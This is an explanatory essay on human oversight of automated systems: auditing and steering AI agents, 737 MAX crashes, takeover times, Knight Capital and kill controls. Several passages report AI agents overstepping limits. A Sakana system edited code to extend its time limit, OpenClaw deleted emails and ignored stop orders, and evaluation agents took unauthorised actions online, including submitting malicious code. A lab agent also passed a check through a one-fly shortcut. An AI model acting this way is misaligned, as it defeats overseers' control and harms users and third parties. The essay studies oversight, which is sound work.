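An AI agent takes a long series of actions as well as giving an answer. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a "goal-plan-execution gap". The agent has to turn a person's goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and can go wrong at either step. They studied a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. Their cases concern three ways of overseeing an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it during the run and steering it beforehand.

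In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent's results were within the permitted margin, and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded. When they checked its work, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speeds happened to be close to the group average.

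Suppose five flies speed up by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average increase is 6, and an agent that looks only at the third fly also gets 6. If it had looked only at the first fly, it would have got 2. A scientist who checked only the final number would accept the third-fly shortcut and could not tell what the agent would do with the next set of flies. This is why the laboratory had to audit the method as well as the result.

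However, auditing takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test that asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read it, probably longer than it would take to look up the answer. The log also may not show why an agent chose one tool over another or dropped a constraint. Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, and they warn against relying on the agent's own account of its reasons.

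A simpler aid for monitoring is a graph of the data. Another task was to classify each moment of a fly's leg movement as planted on the ground or swinging through the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong before the classification begins. He also liked having a visible speed threshold, with the leg counted as planted below 20 millimetres per second and as moving above it, because he could see on the graph whether the rule made sense.

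This is close to what the designers at NOVA Chemicals were trying to do, since it reduces a mass of data to a few cues that an expert can judge at a glance. But the same task produced an error that could not be seen in the plot. Python numbers the first item in a list as zero, while MATLAB numbers it as one. If an agent moves data between them without allowing for this, it can shift every label by one video frame, and the program will still run and the lines will still alternate. A scientist could catch the error with a short test clip in which the correct label for every frame is known.

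The case is also weaker evidence about live monitoring than it may seem, because the laboratory ran its agents under fixed conditions and examined the outputs and logs afterwards instead of watching continuously. The plot therefore shows what a useful monitoring display might contain, but not whether anyone would spot a fault in time to stop the agent. Passi and Singh regard monitoring as harder than auditing because the person has to make sense of the same amount of information while it is still changing.

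Steering lets scientists do some of the work before the run, when they have more time. A scientist could tell the agent to average each fly's data separately, or deny it access to certain files. The laboratory's staff disagreed about how much to specify. A minimal prompt stated the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps and helper functions. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt might "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that an agent could pass by assembling what the scientists had already worked out.

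That matters for a test of the agent's ability, but somebody who only wants correct results has no reason to withhold the method. However, in one small trial the maximal prompt used more computing than the minimal one, which was the reverse of what the lead researcher had expected, though the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt. A scientist also has to foresee a mistake to forbid it, and nobody would think to write "do not use one fly to represent the others" until an agent had done it.

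The overseer also has to know whether a limit they set is a barrier or only an instruction, because a limit that the system can rewrite offers little control. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research and gave its experiments a time limit. When some of them ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Passi and Singh argue that developers tend to provide pause buttons and approval prompts because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. They say developers should show fewer but more relevant details, and organisations that use agents should give reviewers time, training and access to records. They argue this well from their cases, but they do not count how often reviewers caught or missed an error, so it is unclear how much difference these changes would make.

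### Testing with planted faults

The most direct way to test whether overseers can see what a system is doing is to plant faults and count how many they catch. Airports already do something similar, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Screeners learn immediately afterwards whether they spotted the planted image. Asking screeners whether they understand the machine would be easier, but their answers may be unreliable, because Steyvers's participants became more confident without becoming more accurate.

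Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and distinguish three levels of ambition. At the lowest level, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the next, the person detects the system's errors and decides whether to override it. At the highest, the person and the system together do better than either alone, so the person must also accept correct outputs. A test therefore has to include plenty of faultless cases, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted fault but make the system useless.

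The faults also have to be rare and unannounced. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. The pilots of Flight 447 had practised stalls in a simulator at much lower altitude, in sessions where they expected the warning and had prepared the response. Their performance in those sessions did little to predict what they would do at night over the Atlantic.

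Rarity makes a good test expensive. If an overseer catches all of n planted faults, the true miss rate could still be as high as roughly

3 / n

at the usual 95% confidence level. Catching all 30 faults is therefore compatible with missing one in ten. If only one case in 100 contains a fault, planting 30 takes 3,000 cases, which at five minutes each is 250 hours of work. An employer can spread this over many overseers, but then learns about the group and not about any one person.

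Such tests could distinguish quite clearly between the three views. An employer could give two groups the same faults and the same amount of time, but give one group the current display and the other an improved one. If the improved display raises detection to an acceptable level, the first view is right about that system. If people still miss the faults with the best display anyone can build, the employer needs automatic protection or should not use the system. If reviewers catch the faults when they have an hour but miss them on a normal working day, the employer has to change the workload, because the display was not the main problem.

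The biology laboratory found two faults that would suit a test of people who review AI agents. An experimenter could replace the group average with the figures for one typical fly, or shift every label by one frame, and hide the altered results among correct ones. Reviewers who saw only the final numbers could not catch the first fault.

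## Is there time to act, and is the control within reach?

A scientist who doubts an agent's figures can spend an afternoon checking them before anyone relies on the result, but a pilot, driver or trader may have only minutes or seconds to notice a fault, understand it, decide what to do, reach a control and wait for it to work. After an accident, investigators can often work out which of these steps took too long.

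When an overseer doesn't act in time, people who want a human to keep the final say tend to ask for a better control or more practice. Supporters of automatic protection conclude that nobody should have relied on the overseer. Both sides can cite the Boeing 737 MAX, because three crews faced the same fault within five months and one landed safely.

### Three flights with the same fault

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, compares two Lion Air flights and one Ethiopian Airlines flight. On each, the left-hand sensor gave a false angle of attack, about 20 degrees too high on the Lion Air flights and 59 on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. The false readings triggered the MCAS software, which lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by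 hand with the wing flaps retracted.

Pilots routinely use a thumb switch to adjust the stabiliser, which they call trimming, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. The switch could also stop an MCAS command or reverse its effect, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot's last input. A single command could last nine or ten seconds and move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees in that direction, so two uncorrected commands would take it to the limit.

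To end the sequence, the crew had to flip two cut-out switches between their seats, which disconnected the electric motor. After that they could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand.

Lion Air Flight 043 left Bali for Jakarta on 28 October 2018. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and never stopped. He gave control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and worked out that his own were wrong. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain switched off the electric trim. When he switched it on again, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off and left it off. The crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming with the hand wheel. It had taken them three minutes and 40 seconds to find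 this solution, and MCAS had activated 12 times in that period.

In his written report, the captain mentioned the conflicting speed and altitude readings but not the stick shaker or the cut-out switches. An engineer worked on the reported symptoms and released the aircraft. The next morning another crew flew it as Flight 610, and the cockpit recorder captured no discussion of the previous day's faults.

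Just over nine minutes passed between the first nose-down command on Flight 610 and the crash. The previous crew had solved the problem in three minutes and 40 seconds. The pilots of Flight 610 spent much of their time on a different problem. The false sensor reading had also corrupted the captain's speed and altitude displays, so he asked the first officer to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not do them, and then could not find the checklist. He began reading it three minutes and 40 seconds after the captain's first request, but stopping MCAS required a different checklist. The crew had told air traffic controllers about a flight control problem but had not declared an emergency, and the controllers gave them eight heading changes.

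The captain kept the aircraft up by countering MCAS with the thumb switch more than 20 times in six minutes. Each full correction gave the crew more time. The time available can therefore grow while somebody counters the fault and shrink abruptly when they stop. Near the end, the captain handed over to the first officer without mentioning how much he had been trimming. In the next minute, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 23 seconds in all, while the first officer trimmed it up for about 10. The first officer pulled on the column with a force of up to 103 pounds but could not stop the dive.

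### The three-second assumption

Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals because the software worked in the background and pilots were not expected to encounter it in normal flight. Boeing reasoned that if it went wrong, pilots would recognise the fault as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had memorised a procedure that included the cut-out switches.

The NTSB lists four assumptions behind this. Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted command and could counter it by moving the controls in the usual way. Doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength. They would immediately re-trim to relieve the force on the column, and they would follow the memorised procedure. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make these assumptions, and Boeing expected pilots to begin responding within three seconds.

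Boeing's estimate of three seconds was fair for a pilot's reflex to pull back on the column. The captain of Flight 610 did so in less than two seconds, and the response on Flight 043 took two or three. But pulling did not stop MCAS. The captain of Flight 610 did not use the trim switch until the first command had run for ten seconds, and he took eight seconds to use it the next time. The outcome depended on t(understand), which was 220 seconds on Flight 043, while the crew of Flight 610 never understood the fault.

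The fault also looked different from the one in the procedure. A runaway stabiliser keeps moving, whereas MCAS moved the stabiliser for a few seconds, stopped, and started again after the pilot had reversed the movement. The trim wheels spin audibly when the stabiliser moves, but the stick shaker may have drowned them out.

Boeing's simulator tests could not have revealed this delay. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but they did not simulate the false sensor reading that would have triggered it, so the test pilots faced no stick shaker or conflicting speed readings. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated MCAS commands and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed a crew would fully correct each one. But a congressional investigation reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012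 and had called the outcome catastrophic.

The NTSB found that the crews on the three flights responded differently from one another and that none responded as assumed. It recommended that safety assessments account for every alert a fault could set off. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing how pilots respond. A joint study by the FAA and industry had found such methods lacking in 2002.

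The report did not analyse the pilots' actions, as NTSB explained when it published the recommendations, so it does not rule out that a better crew would have coped. The first officer of Flight 610 had a record of difficulty with procedures and manual flying, and the crew of Flight 043 worked out what to do. But that crew had a third pilot to help, and a manufacturer cannot choose which crew will face the fault.

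### A wheel that would not turn

In November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive to 737 MAX operators. It described the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to use the cut-out switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. The crew of Ethiopian Flight 302 therefore had information that neither Lion Air crew had received.

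According to AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance*, the first officer called for the cut-out switches at 5:40:35, about two and a half minutes after take-off. That was about 35 seconds after the first MCAS command, roughly a sixth of the time the crew of Flight 043 took to find the right response.

The captain had not fully trimmed the aircraft before the crew cut power to the electric trim, so it was still nose-heavy. They had to keep pulling on the column, and only the hand wheel could relieve the load. They found that manual trim was not working, according to the preliminary report, as summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation.

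The likely reason is speed. The engines stayed close to take-off power, and the aircraft accelerated past its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The force of the air on the stabiliser grows with the square of the speed, so it is about twice as great at 350 knots as at 250. Pulling back on the column adds to this force and makes the wheel still harder to turn. Pilots can reduce the force by letting the nose drop for a moment while they turn the wheel, but the aircraft loses height. Aviation Week reported in May 2019 that a crew who tried this in a simulator lost 8,000 feet, and Flight 302 was only a few thousand feet above the ground.

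About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the crew had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The crew had noticed the fault, identified the procedure and reached the switches in time. They failed at t(effect), because the switches stopped MCAS but did not undo what it had already done, and the control that could undo it had become too heavy to use. The FAA's directive included a note that pilots could use the electric trim to reduce the forces before cutting it off. The order mattered, and a crew in a hurry could easily get it wrong.

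Investigators still disagree about how much this explains. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, Ethiopia's final report attributed the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS and described its activation as unrecoverable. The NTSB (2023) accepted that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report had paid too little attention to human performance. It argued that a crew who managed the situation properly, using the existing procedures, could have recovered the aircraft.

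The American position may be correct about what was possible, but a designer who relies on pilots needs to know how likely they are to succeed. Three flights are too few to estimate a success rate. Still, engineers at process plants assume that an operator fails at least one time in ten, even with a clear alarm and a defined response. These crews had no clear alarm, and before November 2018 they had no procedure that described their fault.

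### Drivers who have to take over

Drivers usually have less time than these pilots did. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies, many of them in simulators. Across 520 experimental conditions, drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to take over, but the average for a single condition ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers responded more slowly if they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road. They responded faster if the situation was urgent or if the warning was a sound or a vibration. They also responded faster if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, an advantage that a driver who last took over three months ago would not have.

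Conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread, so an average that fits the time budget can hide many late responses. If takeover times follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share that arrive too late is

1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of the distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. Suppose that drivers doing something else take eight seconds on average, with a standard deviation of three seconds, and the car gives them ten. About a quarter of them will be late. To get that down to 1%, the car would have to give them 15 seconds. Real response times usually have a longer tail of slow responses than a normal distribution, so 15 might not be enough.

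Drivers can also have hold of the wheel before they are in full control of the car. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over.

UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane, includes rules for when the driver doesn't respond. When the car nears the limits of what it can handle, it issues a "transition demand", a warning that the driver must take over. The warning has to intensify within four seconds. If the driver has not taken over after ten seconds, the car may start braking to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 kilometres per hour, the highest speed the regulation permits, the car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds and another 160 while it stops.

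Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time, but the design does not depend on the driver responding in time, because the car stops if nobody acts. Under the regulation, the car also has to brake for sudden obstacles itself rather than give the driver ten seconds to respond, and after a severe failure it may begin to stop at once.

### Tempe, 2018

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, gave its safety driver far less warning. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a dark road on the night of 18 March 2018. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. It discarded the record of her previous movement each time, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent.

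Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point so that false alarms would not make the car brake hard. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. The safety driver, who had been looking down, looked up about a second before the crash. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

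Nobody could have responded to that alert, but a driver watching the road would not have needed it. At 43 miles per hour, the car covered about 108 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard can stop in about 55 metres. Federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. She may not have been visible in the dark as soon as the radar detected her, so the real margin was probably smaller.

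Both the person and the machine therefore had time to prevent this death. Volvo later simulated the crash with its standard emergency braking switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations. Uber had given up this braking, which needed about a second, and relied instead on a person who had to be looking in the right direction at that moment.

### A button the driver had to hold down

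People may be unable to use a control that is only a few inches away. On 28 August 2009, an off-duty highway patrol officer was driving a borrowed Lexus near San Diego when a floor mat meant for another model trapped the accelerator. The car reached more than 100 miles per hour. A passenger had time to telephone the emergency services before the car crashed, killing all four people in it.

The Lexus had a button instead of an ignition key. When the car was parked, a short press switched the engine off. When it was moving, the driver had to hold the button down for about three seconds, and no label on the dashboard explained this. The delay was meant to prevent the engine from cutting out if a driver brushed against the button on a motorway. But a driver who jabs at the button in a panic, with no result, will probably decide that it doesn't work and try something else.

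At 100 miles per hour, a car travels 134 metres in the three seconds that the button had to be held. The driver probably still had enough time, since the emergency lasted long enough for a telephone call. The greater difficulty was knowing that the button had to be held, especially in a borrowed car, and nobody knows whether he tried holding it.

Factory emergency stops must work with a single action. That rule would have prevented this, but it would also have led to some accidental shutdowns. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, later compromised by letting drivers stop the engine with either three quick presses or one long one. Many people press a button repeatedly anyway when it doesn't seem to work. Toyota also added software that cuts the engine's power if the driver presses the brake and the accelerator together, so a driver who keeps braking can cut the power without knowing about the button.

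### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Traders at Knight Capital had much longer to act than any of these drivers. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. In late July 2012 its technicians installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges, but they missed one of the eight. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an old function, which was still on the eighth server.

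At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began sending staff automatic emails that mentioned an error, and they sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alarms, and staff did not generally read them. Knight did not act on them in the 89 minutes it had before it could lose any money.

When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders because the old function no longer registered when customers' orders had been filled. Over the next 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than four million trades in 154 different shares. Staff could see that something was wrong but did not know which part of the system was causing it, and they looked for the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made things worse because those servers then began running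 the old function too.

Knight lost about $460 million, or $10 million a minute, and survived only because investors rescued it. Its staff could have stopped the losses by disconnecting the servers from the market, but Knight had no written procedure for when to do this, and its technicians were trying to diagnose the fault first. They did not need to understand the fault to disconnect the servers, just as an escalator passenger can press the stop button without knowing why a scarf is caught.

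A limit could have worked much sooner. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that would block further orders. By the end, the company had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion it did not own. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about one second.

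In 2012, American rules already required brokers to have such automatic limits. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, fined Knight $12 million the following year for lacking them. Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to check the price, value and volume of each order before sending it. The rules also require a kill function that can immediately cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders, and monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds. At Knight's rate, a firm could acquire about $12 million of unwanted positions in those five seconds, before anyone had read the alert. The kill function is still useful when a fault stays within the limits and a person may notice it only from the pattern of trades.

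### Supervisors who are somewhere else

Remote supervision adds the problem that one person may be responsible for many machines. Waymo's driverless taxis can ask staff in a control centre to confirm what to do in an unusual situation. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said they got through more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes asked for confirmation first, and so many asked at once that a backlog formed. Some stood in the road while they waited, which added to the congestion.

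The same arithmetic limits how many alarms an operator can handle. Suppose 20 people are on duty and each car's request takes 30 seconds to answer, so they can answer 40 a minute. If a blackout raises the rate to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait five minutes, even though the staff are working as fast as usual. These figures are invented, but they show why a response time measured on a quiet afternoon is a poor guide to response times in a citywide emergency.

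Waymo could have hired enough staff for the worst day, but they would have had almost nothing to do on other days. Instead, it announced that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could make more decisions without staff input. That reduces the demand on staff, but it also means that people check fewer of the cars' decisions during a power cut.

The user of an AI agent may have to go to another room to stop it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, was using an agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. She had told it to ask before acting, but it began deleting messages. She was watching on her phone and typed orders to stop, but they had no effect. She had to run to the computer where the agent was operating and end the program there. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails.

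Yue immediately noticed the problem, understood it and knew what would stop it. Almost all the delay was in t(reach). Her messages to the agent were instructions it had to interpret, and the control that could end the program regardless of its interpretation was on another machine. If an agent deletes two messages a second, a user who needs a minute to reach the computer loses another 120. This single incident became known because of the user's job, so it does not show how often such controls are out of reach. But a developer could reduce the delay for all users by adding a button on the phone that halts the program directly.

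### Two incidents in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), so the people involved had much more time than Yue. But as Perez notes, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was responsible. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until four days later.

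OpenAI, which ran the agents, therefore did not know they were involved until nine days after the attack began. In the meantime, Hugging Face could protect its own systems but could not stop the agents at their source. OpenAI could have stopped them but did not know that it needed to. When the victim and the operator are different organisations, t(understand) has to include the time it takes to find out whose system it is. A clear label on test traffic, or a phone number that the victim could call, might shorten that time more than a faster switch would.

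The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident that month. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, describes a cyber evaluation in which, in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given them internet access. It noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and within an hour it had ended the runs and isolated the machines. It found no resulting harm outside the test.

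An hour is much better than nine days, but the institute's hour began when it noticed the transfers, whereas the nine days began with the attack itself. The institute may have missed earlier signs. It also had an easier job, because it ran the agents, watched the network and controlled the machines. Even an hour would have been too long for some actions. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer prevented this by refusing to accept the code. The maintainer was a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, so nobody had to stop the agent in time.

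### Timed drills

Accident reconstructions show which step failed but not how often overseers succeed, because investigators rarely study cases in which someone stopped the system in time. An organisation can measure this directly by introducing a harmless fault and timing the response. Timing should start when the fault first becomes detectable and end when a record outside the system shows that the activity has stopped. If timing ends when someone presses the button, the drill will miss cases like Flight 302, in which the crew used the right switches but still could not recover.

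Tests also need a realistic workload. Boeing's tests measured how pilots responded to a moving stabiliser, but the crews in the accidents also had to deal with a shaking control column, conflicting airspeed readings and radio calls. A useful drill would have included all of these and used ordinary airline crews who weren't told which fault to expect. American, European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators used airline pilots of varying experience to evaluate the new training for the 737 MAX's return to service in 2020. A realistic test of a driverless taxi fleet would involve hundreds of cars needing help at once. An AI agent should be tested while its user is away from the computer and doing something else.

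An opinion piece in Eurasia Review proposes a similar standard for military AI. Each program would have to measure how long it takes to withdraw a system's authority everywhere it is operating and get it into a safe mode, including when failures occur partway through a task. The article warns that a good average can hide occasional delays that exceed a critical deadline. It also recommends repeating the assessment when the model, its tools or its permissions change. It offers no results from programs that have tried these proposals.

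The slowest responses take the most drills to measure. By the same rule as for planted faults, an organisation needs about 300 drills without a late response before it can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 would be late. An airline can do that in simulators, and a company running AI agents can do it on copies of its systems. A chemical plant cannot stage 300 realistic emergencies, so it has to run fewer drills and leave a generous allowance for error.

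If ordinary crews with a full workload finish in time in nearly every drill, the designer has a good case for relying on them. If they fail because they cannot find a checklist or reach a switch, the designer can fix the problem and run the drill again. If the fastest crews still need 30 seconds and the harm occurs within ten, training will not be enough, and the machine has to act first.

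## Do people use a control that works?

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his clothing and pulled it tight around his throat. There was a marked stop button nearby. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026) reports that more than a dozen people went past and two of them tried briefly to help, but nobody pressed the button. Elevator World reports that the first emergency call came after about 18 minutes. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, more than twenty minutes after the man fell, and he died ten days later.

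The two people who tried to help had seen that he was in trouble, but Perez notes that they pulled at him and then moved on. They may not have noticed the button, or may have thought it was for staff. Everyone who passed could also see others passing. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a waiting room. Three-quarters of the people waiting alone reported it, but somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups of three. Still, Perez cites a study of security footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, so the inaction at Davis station may have been unusual.

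The MBTA, which runs the station, then launched a campaign to remind riders that they can press the button. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and another rider stopped it within about two minutes. The woman had a hand injury, according to Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026).

These two accidents cannot show that the campaign worked. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider who pressed the button in July was just ahead of the woman when she fell. Most of the people in February, by contrast, came across a man who was already on the ground. The February video had also been in the news since May, and riders may have learned more from it than from the campaign. If riders pressed the button in half of all such accidents regardless of what the MBTA did, a failure followed by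 a success would still happen a quarter of the time.

Riders had also used these buttons long before the campaign. In September 2021 an escalator at Boston's Back Bay station failed and sent nine people to hospital, according to Streetsblog Mass' *More Stair Struggles* (2021). Witnesses told CBS News that it had suddenly started running backwards and that a passenger found the stop button and hit it. The Davis cases show only that an ordinary rider could find and operate the button on the escalator there, and that a marked button had not been enough in February.

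Perez reports that Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

### Landings that pilots should have abandoned

Highly trained professionals also leave working controls unused. An airliner coming in to land should be stable by 1,000 feet above the runway, or 500 feet in clear weather. That means it is at the right speed, on the right path and descending at a normal rate, with its wheels and flaps set for landing. If it isn't, airline rules normally require a go-around, in which the pilots use the controls they already have in hand to add power, climb away and try again.

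In 2017 Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis reported for the Flight Safety Foundation that crews go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Roughly 3.5% of approaches are unstable, so out of 100,000 approaches, about 3,500 should end in a go-around but only about 105 do.

The Foundation's project surveyed more than 2,000 pilots about unstable approaches they had flown. Those who had continued to land tended to think they could still correct the problem. They saw less risk in continuing, and had discussed the instability less with the other pilot, than those who had broken off the approach. Many considered their airline's criteria unrealistic, and they did not expect managers to object if they broke them. Pilots gave these reasons from memory, after landings that had turned out well, so some may be justifications rather than causes.

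Pilots are less reckless than the 3% figure makes them look. Many unstable approaches miss the criteria by only a few knots, and nearly all of them end in a normal landing. Going around is also risky, because pilots rarely do it and have to change the aircraft's speed, direction and configuration quickly near the ground. But the Foundation estimated that a timely go-around could have prevented more than half of the accidents it reviewed. A pilot cannot tell in advance which unstable approach will end in an accident, and each safe landing makes the rule seem less necessary.

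An airline can treat the problem as one of management by adopting criteria that its pilots believe in and asking about every approach that breaks them. Or engineers can add a warning. Perez says the industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find difficult to ignore. These warnings still leave the decision to the crew.

### A leak in Richmond

On 6 August 2012 an operator at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a pipe leaking in the crude oil unit. Firefighters, managers and operators met to work out whether they could deal with the leak while the unit kept running. Workers began removing the pipe's insulation to find the hole. About two and a half hours after the operator found the leak, the pipe ruptured and a cloud of hydrocarbon vapour surrounded 19 employees. All of them escaped before or soon after the vapour caught fire. About 15,000 people from the area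 sought medical treatment.

They could see the leak and had enough time to shut down the unit. Chevron had a policy that allowed any employee to stop unsafe work, but the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated, concluded that the policy had not worked that day. An employee might hold back because shutting down a crude unit is expensive, and a junior worker who sees several experienced people discussing a repair may assume they have already decided it is safe to continue.

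Under federal law, as Perez explains, a worker who notices a hazard has only the right to refuse work that he reasonably believes would kill or seriously injure him. Refusing protects the worker but leaves the unit running. California's later rule lets any employee recommend a shutdown but leaves the order to the unit's qualified operator. This makes sense because an abrupt halt can release flammable material, so whoever gives the order needs to know the shutdown sequence. A mistaken recommendation does much less harm than a mistaken shutdown, so more people can safely be allowed to make recommendations.

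The rule does not by itself make anyone speak up. In Richmond, a recommendation would still have had to come from someone surrounded by senior colleagues. A refinery could judge the rule by counting how many recommendations its employees make and how many lead to a shutdown. If it records no recommendations in several years, its managers should ask whether employees think making one will hurt their careers.

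### The line-stop cord

Toyota tries to make stopping the line an ordinary part of the job. On its assembly lines, a worker who notices a defect or falls behind pulls a cord that runs alongside the line. A light comes on, a tune plays, and a team leader comes to help. The line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point at the end of the work area, and if the team leader has solved the problem by then, a second pull cancels the stop. Most pulls therefore cause little or no lost production.

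In the 2000s, journalists reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week. Workers at a Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, had a similar cord and reportedly pulled it about twice a week. The plants made different vehicles, and nobody controlled for the number of defects, but it is hard to believe that Ford's workers saw only a thousandth as many problems.

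A factory in Fremont, California, offers a better comparison because many of the workers stayed the same. General Motors ran it until 1982, and its workers understood that they must not stop the line. In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened it as a joint venture called NUMMI, and most of the people it first hired had worked at the old plant. Toyota gave them the cord, and they used it. Paul Adler, who studied NUMMI, reported in 1993 that its quality and productivity soon came close to those of Toyota's Japanese plants. Toyota also introduced teams, new training and a commitment to avoid layoffs, so the cord doesn't explain all of the improvement. Still, the same people who had let defects pass under one management stopped the line under another, which strongly supports the view that a control depends on the organisation around it.

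Frequent use also teaches people what happens when they use a control. A Toyota worker who sees something dangerous has probably pulled the cord many times and knows how the team leader will react. A refinery worker may consider recommending a shutdown once in a career, with no idea what will happen to someone who does. However, designers can copy the cord only where a stop causes little disruption. Pilots cannot go around every few days just for practice, but airlines can have them do it regularly in a simulator.

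### Following the machine

All these people had a reason to keep going, such as a schedule or a supervisor. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether the machine itself could stop people from acting. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, watching several gauges and responding to certain events. Half had a computer aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

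Students with the aid responded to 59% of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 97% for students who had no aid and watched the gauges. On six other occasions, the aid gave students an instruction that the gauges showed was wrong, and they followed it about 65% of the time. Students with the aid showed both forms of automation bias, although they could have checked the gauges at any time.

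Professional experience did not stop pilots from relying too much on automation. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 25 airline pilots missed about half of the automation failures that came without a cockpit alert. When the computer falsely reported an engine fire, they shut down the engine, although the other engine instruments were normal. Afterwards, about two-thirds of them remembered another sign of fire that had not been there, so an investigator who relied on their accounts would have wrongly concluded that they had checked.

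Skitka and her colleagues then looked for remedies and found that people made fewer errors when they expected to answer for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. But crews of two made about as many errors as people working alone. This bears on the AI Act's requirement that two people confirm a facial recognition match, though the Act requires them to do so separately. The two people in the experiment worked together, and each could assume that the other was watching the gauges.

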